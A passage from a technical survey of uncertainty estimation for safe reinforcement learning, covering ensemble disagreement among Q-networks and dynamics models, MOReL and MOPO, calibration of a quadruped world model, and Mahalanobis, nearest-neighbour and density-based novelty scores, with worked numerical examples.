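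The trained car still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic without the flag, but had none in the 100 test episodes with it. In one of the original collisions, the coefficient had risen sharply while the car was failing to brake. Hoel and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such events, arguing that the networks seldom train on these states, so the trainable parts never learn to cancel the priors there.

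They also raised the speed of the other vehicles to as much as 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. The flag prevented most of the resulting collisions and triggered in more episodes as speeds moved further from the training range. They left a more systematic way of setting the threshold to future work.

### Uncertainty from later steps

A truck's lane change can begin in ordinary traffic and end in a situation the agent has never encountered. The uncertainty of the lane change's Q-value should therefore include the agent's uncertainty about later steps.

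In an ensemble, the targets pass this uncertainty back to earlier states. Suppose an action always leads from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$ without reward, and five networks value $s_2$ at 12, 9, 11, 14 and 8. If each network trains on its own target with a discount factor of 0.99, their values for the action in $s_1$ become 11.88, 8.91, 10.89, 13.86 and 7.92, so almost all of the spread remains. If they all train on the average, 10.8, their values all become 10.69 and the spread disappears, although no network has learned anything new about $s_2$. Similarly, Osband and colleagues proved that when a method fits a mean and a variance to each target by ordinary squared error, the best-fitting variance is zero, however uncertain the target is.

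Many algorithms train every network in an ensemble toward a shared target, often the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation, to keep estimates cautious. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed that this can have the opposite effect. With separate targets, training passes the signed differences between networks back along the path, and the agent takes the standard deviation at the end, so the penalty cannot be negative. With a shared target, training takes the standard deviation first, then passes it back through weights that describe how an update at one state-action pair shifts the estimate at another. Some of these weights can be negative, so the accumulated penalty can become a bonus for uncertain actions. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear models and small random datasets. Ensemble approximations that need less computation, including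 networks that share layers, did not match fully separate networks on the harder tasks.

An agent can also compute the backward flow of uncertainty explicitly. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, define

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

Here $\nu(s,a)$ is the local uncertainty about the reward and next state, and $\bar P$ is the average estimate of the transition probabilities. The formula leaves out discounting and applies to episodes of fixed length. An action with no local uncertainty can still have a high $u$ if it leads to states where local uncertainty is high.

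The equation adds variances because standard deviations do not add along a path. If ten steps each contribute an independent variance of 0.1, the total variance and the standard deviation are both 1. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 3.16, and a flag based on that sum would raise false alarms on long routes just because they are long.

The solution $u$ is an upper bound on the variance of the Q-value. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state whose value has a variance of 4, and otherwise to a state whose value is certain. If the probabilities are known, the variance of the Q-value is 0.5² × 4 = 1, but the equation gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. The bound equals the variance only when there is no epistemic uncertainty or when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a corrected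 equation whose solution equals the variance.

The exact variance is not obviously the better score for safety, because it gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. If the action leads to the uncertain state 1% of the time, that state's standard deviation of 2 adds only 0.02 to the standard deviation of the Q-value. The networks would give almost the same value to an action that occasionally leads to a completely unfamiliar state, and the score would rise only after the agent had reached that state.

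### Splitting the spread into two kinds

Ordinary Q-networks estimate only the average return, so disagreement among them is a poor measure of how much returns vary by chance. In a coin example from Osband and colleagues, a belief about the probability of heads narrows around 0.5 with more flips, while a learned distribution of outcomes stays split between heads and tails.

An ensemble whose members each predict a distribution of returns can measure both, using the formula from Clements and colleagues that splits the total variance. In practice they use only two networks, A and B:

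$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A, y_i^B\big)$$

For the earlier pair of models, where one predicted returns of 2 and 10 and the other predicted 4 and 8, these formulas give an epistemic part of 2 and an aleatoric part of 8, instead of 1 and 9. The formulas treat the two models as samples from a larger set of plausible models, and correct for the fact that two samples lie closer to their own average than to the average of the whole set.

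The covariance matters because ignorance distorts the quantiles a single network predicts away from the data, so their spread does not measure chance alone. On the windy cliff path, Clements and colleagues compared two cautious agents, one penalising the spread within a single network and the other penalising the covariance. Both learned to take the safe path, but the first overestimated the role of chance, took longer to find that path and fell more often along the way.

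*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* adds a term for errors that all the networks share:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_\delta = \big(\Theta - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2 + \hat{\mathcal E}$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal E}$ is the disagreement and $\Theta$ is the target computed from the observed reward and next state. If every network predicts 10 and the target is 4, the disagreement is zero but the new score is 36. Networks with the same structure and learning rule can converge on the same mistake, which disagreement alone would miss. But the target can only be computed after the action, so the new score can be used to guide training or flag poor earlier estimates, but not to block an action before the agent takes it.

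Even a good estimate of spread can lose information when an agent treats each action separately. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examine a common method that takes the lowest Q-value in the ensemble for every action. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 10. Both networks value a policy that picks each action half the time at 6, but the method values it at 2. They replace the separate minimums with an ellipsoid, a region that covers 90% of the networks' joint estimates. With only 1,000 recorded transitions from a simulated lunar lander, this raised the normalised return from 69 to 97. With 100,000 transitions the increase was smaller, from 98 to 104. They measured returns and not flags, but a threshold on each action's spread also ignores correlations between the actions' estimates. If the networks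 disagree about how good a state is but agree on which action is best there, every action gets a high uncertainty score.

### Ensembles that fail to notice unfamiliar states

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) trained ten-member ensembles on separate clusters of points in a simple curve-fitting test. The networks should have disagreed in the gaps between clusters, but their spread collapsed there, with or without standard random priors. These priors were nearly straight lines over the whole range, so a network that had learned to cancel its prior on both sides of a gap probably also cancelled it in between. Priors made of random cosine waves kept the spread wide in the gaps, but they require the designer to choose how quickly the waves vary, which is much like choosing the length scale of a Gaussian process.

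They found a second problem in the training targets. Rearranging the loss shows that the trainable part of each network learns from an altered reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, p_k(s',a') - p_k(s,a)$$

If the true reward is 1 and the prior is 3 at the current pair and −2 at the next, the altered reward is 1 − 1.98 − 3 = −3.98. The prior acts as noise in the reward, and bootstrapping spreads this noise to other estimates. Diaz-Bone and colleagues train separate parts of the network to learn the reward, cancel the prior and carry the remaining uncertainty backwards. On a simulated pole-balancing task, this made the spread better at separating states the policy often visits from those it rarely visits. The spread also matched the actual value errors more closely.

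Offline agents cannot test a doubtful estimate. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a bootstrapped ensemble alone did not give good enough uncertainty estimates. Their method keeps the policy close to the recorded actions early in training, while the networks are still unreliable, and gradually relaxes this constraint.

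Disagreement carries some information. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the early gap between two Q-networks in one training run predicted how far the Q-values of separately trained agents would differ, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 across 18 tasks. That result compares whole tasks, but flagging risky regions requires comparing individual state-action pairs. *BCPPO* (2026) found that missing data increased the spread of estimates, but that the size of the spread did not generally track the prediction error or the probability of extreme outcomes. Adding networks reduces noise in the measured spread but does not make the networks independent if they learn from the same runs and targets.

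Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) tested value ensembles as detectors most directly, in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. They trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot and then changed its mass, using extra training to widen the range of familiar masses in stages. In two earlier methods, PBRL and RORL, the variance of the Q-values did not separate familiar from unfamiliar masses. After the first stage of extra training, a third method, EDAC, separated them well, but after the second it rarely did. A fourth, DARL, separated them only before any extra training.

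Their own method, UARL, teaches the networks to disagree. It collects data from a simulator with altered physics and adds a loss for each network $i$ on those data:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(Q_i(s,a) - y_i\big)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the network's own target. The loss is largest when the estimate matches the target, so training pushes each network away from the answer it would otherwise learn. With $\delta = 0.01$, an error of 0.03 already removes almost 99% of the penalty. UARL kept familiar and unfamiliar masses apart at every stage. The formula does not require the networks to err in different directions, however, and the designer has to guess which changes in physics will matter.

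Danesh and colleagues used the variance to decide whether a policy was ready to run on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They recorded ten runs of a safe default controller on the robot and computed the variance on those recordings. A policy trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body failed the check, even though it walked steadily in simulation. Further training with changes of up to 3 kilograms brought the variance below the threshold. They applied the same check to ground friction. The accepted policy then completed every 60-second trial on three surfaces, including trials with a 3-kilogram load.

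The accepted policy worked in the trials, but this doesn't show that the rejected one would have failed. Danesh and colleagues also describe the threshold inconsistently, as the 5th percentile of the variance in familiar runs and as a 95% limit. A 5th-percentile threshold would reject 95% of familiar runs, so the second description is probably correct. The method varies one physical property at a time and needs recordings that represent the conditions the robot will face. It also approves or rejects a whole policy before use, so a robot that later meets an unfamiliar situation would still need a score for each action.

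## Disagreement among learned models of the environment

Disagreement among several learned dynamics models can serve as an uncertainty score, just as it can among Q-networks. A dynamics model predicts the next state from a state and an action. This is an easier task than a Q-network's because the recorded data contain the true answer for every example, whereas a Q-network trains on targets that come partly from its own estimates, so its errors feed back into its training. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, consider dynamics models a sounder basis for uncertainty estimates than Q-values, for which such estimates tend to perform poorly.

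### Scoring an action before taking it

The score requires only recorded data and a candidate action:

1. Train $N$ networks on the recorded transitions, each with different starting weights and a different order or subset of the data.
2. Give every network the current state and the candidate action.
3. Measure how far apart the predicted next states are.
4. Flag the action if the result exceeds the threshold.

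The truck could therefore score a lane change while still in its own lane. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) used such a score to plan routes towards state-action pairs where the agent's models disagreed, rather than away from them. Earlier agents recognised novelty only after reaching it by chance. In a chain of 50 states, the new agent explored every transition within about 15 episodes, while two older methods had explored 40% after 60.

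Many of these networks also predict how noisy the outcome will be. The usual design comes from PETS, a method that Chua, Calandra and colleagues published in 2018, in which each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the next state. For a single quantity with observed value $y$, training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

The first term is large if $\sigma$ is small compared with the error, and the second grows with $\sigma$. If a network's predictions are typically off by 2 metres, the best $\sigma$ is 2 metres.

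### Four formulas and a worked example

Let $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ be the mean and covariance matrix that network $i$ predicts, and $\bar\mu$ the average of the means.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Variance of the means | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2$ |
| Largest pairwise distance | $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$ |
| Largest predicted variance | $\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i\rVert_F$ |
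| Jensen–Rényi divergence | $-\ln\Big[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\Big]+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\ln D_{ii}$ |

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. $D_{ij}$ measures how much the predictions of networks $i$ and $j$ overlap:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\Big)$$

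The Jensen–Rényi divergence is the entropy of the networks' pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction cancels out noise that every network predicts.

Suppose three networks predict the gap in metres between the truck and the car behind, one second after each action. If the truck pulls out ahead of the car travelling at 55 metres per second, they predict gaps of 8, 14 and 17. The average is 13, the squared deviations are 25, 1 and 16, and the variance of the means is 42 / 3 = 14. The largest pairwise distance is 17 − 8 = 9. The table compares this with other invented cases.

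| Action | Predicted means | Each network's $\sigma$ | Variance of means | Largest distance | Largest predicted variance | Jensen–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| Pull out ahead of a driver who may accelerate | 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.0002 |
| Pull out ahead of the 55 m/s car | 8, 14, 17 | 0.5 | 14 | 9 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
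| The same, with noisier predictions | 8, 14, 17 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 0.33 |

The largest predicted variance does not compare the networks' predictions with one another, so it is the same for staying in lane as for pulling out ahead of the speeding car. It measures ignorance only if the networks also predict more noise where they lack data, and their training does not ensure this.

The simplest disagreement score is the variance of the networks' predicted means. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) notes that this variance should shrink as data arrive from a region, provided the networks are large enough to fit them. But noise slows this down. After 100 observations, an estimated mean is typically off by 0.05 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.4 if it has a standard deviation of 4. The networks' means will therefore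 differ more in a noisier region, even if it has supplied as much data as a quieter one. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) makes this objection to plain disagreement and instead uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which measures distances between means relative to the predicted noise.

That correction depends on good noise estimates. If the networks predicted a $\sigma$ of 0.01 for staying in lane, the divergence would rise to 1.10, as high as for the speeding car, even though the predictions would still lie within 20 centimetres of each other. Shyam and colleagues reduced the problem by moving every predicted variance 90% of the way towards a fixed upper limit, so their score depended mostly on the means.

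Disagreement about the noise can even lower the score. If two networks predict the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, the divergence is −0.95, below the zero that perfect agreement gives. This happens because the formula uses a version of entropy that gives most weight to likely outcomes and little to unlikely ones, as *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) points out, even though a safety flag is often meant for the unlikely ones.

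*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) describes a controller that checks each candidate setting for disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, measured by Jensen–Rényi divergence. It discards any setting whose divergence exceeds a calibrated threshold, even if its predicted danger is low. It then checks the danger that the ensemble predicts for the remaining settings.

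### MOReL's boundary

A dynamics ensemble lets an offline agent practise inside its own model, without touching the real environment. The risk is that the agent finds actions that earn high rewards only because the model is wrong. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, prevent this by dividing all state-action pairs into known and unknown:

$$U^\alpha(s,a) = \begin{cases}\text{known} & \text{if } D_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\alpha \text{ can be guaranteed}\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

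Here $\hat P$ is the model's distribution over next states and $P$ is the true one. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the model predicts a 2% chance that a known action causes a crash on the next step, the true chance is at most 7%. A state-action pair is unknown whenever this bound is not guaranteed, even if the model is accurate for that pair.

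In the agent's practice environment, every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ on each step there. HALT is the opposite of the imaginary state in R-max, which gives the maximum reward.

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return in the real environment and $J_p(\pi)$ its return in the practice environment. If the starting states are known and $\kappa$ equals the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$, then

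$$J_p(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

A policy that does well in the learned model must therefore do nearly as well in the real environment, if $\alpha$ is small enough. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives an error term of 198, while real returns range only from −100 to 100. Reducing the error term to 1 requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005.

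The theorem also limits the loss from pessimism. Apart from the error term, a policy that first reaches an unknown pair after $T$ steps loses at most $200\gamma^T$ in the same example, which is 73 when $T = 100$ and 1.3 when $T = 500$. Kidambi and colleagues proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case when the data leave out pairs that the best policy needs.

Computing $D_{TV}$ requires knowing the true environment, so the practical version of MOReL flags a state-action pair when the largest distance between any two of four networks' predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. The theorem does not cover this substitute. In tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, an agent without the boundary often got worse after a few hundred updates, while MOReL's agent improved steadily. Its return in the learned model never rose far above its return in the true environment. These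 results are good evidence that the boundary stopped the agent from exploiting the model's errors, but they do not show how many individual flags were correct.

### MOPO's penalty

Yu and colleagues developed a similar method, MOPO, at the same time. It has no boundary and subtracts a penalty from the reward on every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error at every pair, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return. The real return $\eta$ of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

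$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. The learned policy is thus nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, which should include the one that recorded the data.

This guarantee also requires a large penalty. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and no further knowledge of the environment, the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99. An error estimate of 0.01 would then reduce the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for a step. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ instead, and they use the largest predicted variance for $u$, which they acknowledge "lacks theoretical guarantees". Later work often replaces this measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement,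 which the original formula did not measure.

### When a boundary or a penalty is better

Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar ground, while HALT ends the attempt. In the earlier overtaking example, staying earns 0.6 points a second, and overtaking earns 1 point a second minus a single point for the lane change. If overtaking includes two seconds with an uncertainty of 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 5, the penalty is 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 3 points. Over 20 seconds, without discounting, staying earns 12 points and overtaking earns 20 − 1 − 3 = 16, so the truck overtakes. A HALT boundary at an uncertainty of 0.2 would rule out overtaking however much time it saved.

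That flexibility is also a weakness, because enough later reward can outweigh the penalty. If the uncertainty during those two seconds were 1.2, the penalty would be 12, and overtaking would earn only 7. But over 60 seconds, staying earns 36 and overtaking earns 60 − 1 − 12 = 47, so the truck would overtake even though the manoeuvre is just as uncertain. A boundary is therefore better when one mistake could do permanent harm, and a penalty is better when the agent can recover from mistakes or the designer has no good basis for a cut-off. Even MOReL's boundary is absolute only for single state-action pairs, so a policy with a small chance of reaching HALT may still have the highest average return.

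In practice the result depends on how good $u$ is. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include it, although a well-calibrated $u$ and a suitable $\lambda$ should in theory give only safe improvements. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes two later methods that avoid estimating $u$. COMBO directly lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar state-action pairs, and RAMBO trains the model to be pessimistic. Both methods produce cautious policies but no uncertainty score for flagging risky pairs.

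Neither MOReL nor MOPO protects the agent from hazards that its training data cover well. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proved that sufficiently pessimistic methods, including these two, keep an agent close to its data in the long run, even if the recorded rewards are wrong. Such an agent is safe if the data contain only safe states, which García and Fernández's method also requires.

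Both methods also use the score only during training. The finished policy runs without an uncertainty check unless the designer keeps the ensemble running alongside it, as Seo and colleagues do in their safety filter, UNISafe.

### Which scores tracked the model's errors

By 2021 researchers had proposed many of these scores but hardly compared them. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) ran several on the same ensembles, using recorded data from two simulated robots, a running HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. In a transfer test, they trained models on data from one policy and measured prediction errors on data from others. In a second test, they trained agents inside the models without a penalty and picked the policies whose predicted returns were most inflated. They then replayed the actions those policies had taken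 in the models in the real simulator to see where the models had gone wrong.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the model's squared error. A rank correlation of 1 means the score puts all the errors in the right order.

| Score | Transfer, HalfCheetah | Transfer, Hopper | Exploited model, HalfCheetah | Exploited model, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
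| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation adds the average predicted variance to the variance of the means and takes the square root of the sum, so it includes noise as well as disagreement. It came first in every column. The two scores at the bottom depend on the exact shape of each predicted distribution, which Lu and colleagues think the networks estimate too poorly.

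The largest predicted variance did better than the truck example would suggest. The simulators were deterministic, so there was no real noise to predict, and a network's $\sigma$ could reflect only its own errors. On a road with unpredictable drivers, the same score would combine the network's errors with real noise from the drivers' behavior.

Scores that take a maximum also grow with the number of networks. For normally distributed predictions of a single quantity, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.06 standard deviations with four networks and 2.70 with seven. The largest pairwise distance would therefore rise by about 31% even if uncertainty stayed the same, and a threshold tuned for four networks would raise more false alarms with seven. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least as they added networks.

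They also tested whether the scores measure the model's error or the distance from the training data. They marked the 10% of predictions with the largest errors and, separately, the 10% of state-action pairs farthest from any recorded pair. The ensemble standard deviation scored a marked case higher than an unmarked one 90% of the time for errors and 79% of the time for distance. When they marked only the most extreme 1%, the figures were 93% for errors and 90% for distance.

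The models could thus make confident predictions far from the data, and these were sometimes right. This helps avoid false alarms about harmless novelty, but it also means that a low disagreement score does not show that the agent has visited similar states. One possible reason for this confidence, which Lu and colleagues mention, is that neural networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation.

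Errors in the imagined runs tended to come in spikes, after which the model could predict accurately again. This supports using a penalty during training, since HALT would end a run at its first spike.

### A walking robot: errors in the right order but of the wrong size

A rank correlation does not show whether a disagreement of 10 centimetres corresponds to an error of 10 centimetres or 3 metres. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, November 2026) examined this for Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The model's follow-up, RWM-U, trains policies in the simulator and subtracts the disagreement among five networks from the reward, similarly to MOPO.

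Singh rebuilt the model, checked that its losses and gradients matched the released code exactly, and tested both versions on the released data. The data are ten 20-second recordings of an ANYmal D robot at 50 steps a second, which Singh divided into 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

The main claim about the original model held up. Training on the model's own multi-step predictions gave much better long forecasts than training on single steps from true states. At 368 steps, the single-step version's error was 5.9 times as large, and that version did worse on all ten recordings when Singh held each out of training. The single-step version was slightly better at one-step forecasts on short stretches of data.

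Disagreement also ranked the errors well. On the released model, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90 at 100 steps, the length of the forecasts that RWM-U trains on. Errors tend to grow with each step, so a step counter should also rank them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better at every length from eight steps up. On 70 shorter stretches, disagreement also beat the size of the model's predicted movement, another signal that needs no ensemble. Over whole 368-step forecasts, Singh's main test found no clear difference between disagreement and the size of the predicted movement.

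Part of this success came from identifying recordings that were difficult overall. After Singh removed the average effect of each stretch and each forecast step, the linear correlation at 100 steps was 0.39. Disagreement therefore separates bad runs from good ones better than it identifies bad moments within a run, which a flag must do to interrupt a particular action.

The disagreement was far too small compared with the actual errors. If errors follow a normal distribution and the spread is correct, 68% of true values lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. Only 16% did at one step, and 4.6% at 100 steps. At one step, the spread would have needed to be 6.6 times as large to reach 68%.

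### Why the spread was too small

The five ensemble members shared one large recurrent network, which summarises the recent past, and differed only in their small output layers. This shared network held 89% of each member's parameters. If it loses some information about the robot, no output layer can recover that information, and all five members will make the same mistake.

Singh also trained five separate networks with no shared layers. At 100 steps, their average error was 5.2 times the spread of their predictions, compared with 10.5 times for networks with shared layers. A correct spread would give a ratio of 0.8. About 71% of the improvement came from a larger spread and the rest from better predictions. Sharing may not account for the whole difference, because the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and saw the data in different orders.

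The second cause was that, in long forecasts, RWM-U averages the five models' predictions after each step and gives every model this average as its next input. Suppose three models predict that a vehicle moves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per step. If they share the average, all three start the hundredth step at 99 metres and predict 99.9, 100.0 and 100.1. If each model continues from its own predictions, they reach 90, 100 and 110. If the vehicle really moves 0.9 metres per step, the average forecast is 10 metres off, but the spread with the shared average is only about 10 centimetres.

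A third fault affected the noise that each network predicts for itself, which RWM-U computes but does not use in its penalty. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and trains on its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average, this loss is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

Unlike the PETS loss, the RWM-U loss has no term that favours a larger $\sigma$, so it is always lowest when $\sigma$ is zero. In the released RWM-U model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Its developers had taken the low value as a sign that the environment contains little randomness. Singh tested that explanation on artificial data with known noise that varied 25-fold. Under the RWM-U loss, the predicted noise stayed almost constant at about 1/22 of the true level. Under a likelihood loss like that of PETS, the predicted noise had the right average but captured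 only a small part of the variation.

The 4.6% concerns the spread between networks, so this fault does not explain it. Correcting the loss and separating the networks brought no more gain than separating them alone. But the fault would ruin a Jensen–Rényi score, because with so little predicted noise, almost any difference between the means would put the score near its maximum. The fault seems to be rare. Singh found the PETS design in ten of 13 public code repositories, and only one of those ten offered a loss of this kind, as an option.

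### What the repairs achieved

Letting each ensemble member continue from its own predictions raised the share of true values within one standard deviation from 4.6% to 33% at 100 steps. This change requires no retraining, but 33% is still less than half the share expected from well-calibrated predictions.

Singh also tried multiplying the spread by a correction factor. No single factor worked, because the released model needed a factor of 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. With a separate factor for each forecast length, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, the share of errors within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six lengths. The share within two standard deviations was still too low, at 84% instead of 95% at 100 steps, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

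Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so that data may have included these recordings. On recordings that were not used to train Singh's own models, the correction succeeded in only 72 of 180 separate checks, although the pooled share at 100 steps was 67%. Pooling hid that some corrections were too large and others too small.

All the results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and from a small fraction of the original project's data. Singh trained no policies, so it is unknown whether the undersized spread made RWM-U's policies any worse.

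### Ranking and scale

To flag the most uncertain 5% of actions, the spreads only need to rank the actions correctly. If every spread is 6.6 times too small, the same actions are still in the top 5%. In MOPO, adjusting $\lambda$ can also correct for a constant factor.

The scale of ensemble disagreement matters when it is used to estimate the model's actual error. For example, a rule that the predicted gap must be accurate to within 2 metres fails if the estimated error is 2 metres but the true error is 13. The guarantees for MOReL and MOPO also depend on scale because they require a bound on the model's true error, which a rank correlation of 0.90 does not provide.

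A correction that varies with forecast length can also change which actions look most uncertain. For example, if one action has a spread of 0.10 at one step ahead and another has a spread of 0.05 at 100 steps, the first looks less certain. Multiplying these spreads by 6.6 and 31 gives 0.66 and 1.55, which reverses the order. Singh found that such a correction did not change the order of the penalties that RWM-U adds up over a forecast. A flag based on comparing single predictions at different distances into the future would need a separate check.

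## Distance from the training data

Lu and colleagues found that several models can agree on a prediction far from anything in their training data. Distance measures instead compare a state-action pair or a transition directly with the training data. Most need no more than two trained networks, but they measure only how new the pair or transition is.

### An ordinary state, an ordinary action and a new combination

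Suppose a truck can choose any acceleration. In its training data, the gap to the car ahead averages 50 metres with a standard deviation of 20, and the acceleration averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared. The truck usually brakes when the gap is short and speeds up when it is long, and the correlation between gap and acceleration is 0.9. Suppose the gap is now 20 metres and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1.5. Each value is unremarkable on its own, at 1.5 standard deviations from its average, but the data contain almost no examples of speeding up this hard so close to another car.

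The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a pair $z$ and training data with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

With two standardised coordinates $x$ and $y$ and correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the short gap, $x=-1.5$ and $y=1.5$, so $D^2 = 8.55/0.19 = 45$ and $D = 6.7$. The same acceleration with a gap of 80 metres gives a distance of 1.5. If the data follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.03 is above the distance of 99% of familiar pairs, and it flags the short gap but allows the long one. A detector that uses only the state computes 1.5 for both gaps and flags neither.

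Adding the action does not always help. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed simulated runs with faults such as sensor noise and stuck actuators. They measured AUROC, the probability that a score is higher on a disturbed step than on a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. With the action included, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.65 to 0.87 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task. The version with the action also averaged its score over 20 steps and corrected it for the time within the episode, so the action may not explain either change.

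The Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single elliptical cloud. If recorded drivers pass an obstacle half the time on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into the obstacle and has a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

A nearest-neighbour score would detect this, because it measures the distance from $z$ to the closest recorded pair, or to the $k$-th closest. But the score depends on the units, so recording the gap in centimetres instead of metres makes the gap count a hundred times as much. Distances also become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. With independent standard normal coordinates, two random points in two dimensions are 1.8 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 100 dimensions the average is 14.1 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart.

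### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each state-action pair is under the training data, and the score is $u(s,a) = -\log\hat p(s,a)$. The simplest version, a kernel density estimate, places a small bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps up. It can represent both sides of the obstacle, but it needs data everywhere the bumps should overlap. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, a kernel density estimate of the state did better than the Mahalanobis distance on LunarLander, where the state has 8 numbers (0.82 against 0.75). It did worse on Humanoid, a walking robot whose state has 45 numbers (0.67 against 0.96).

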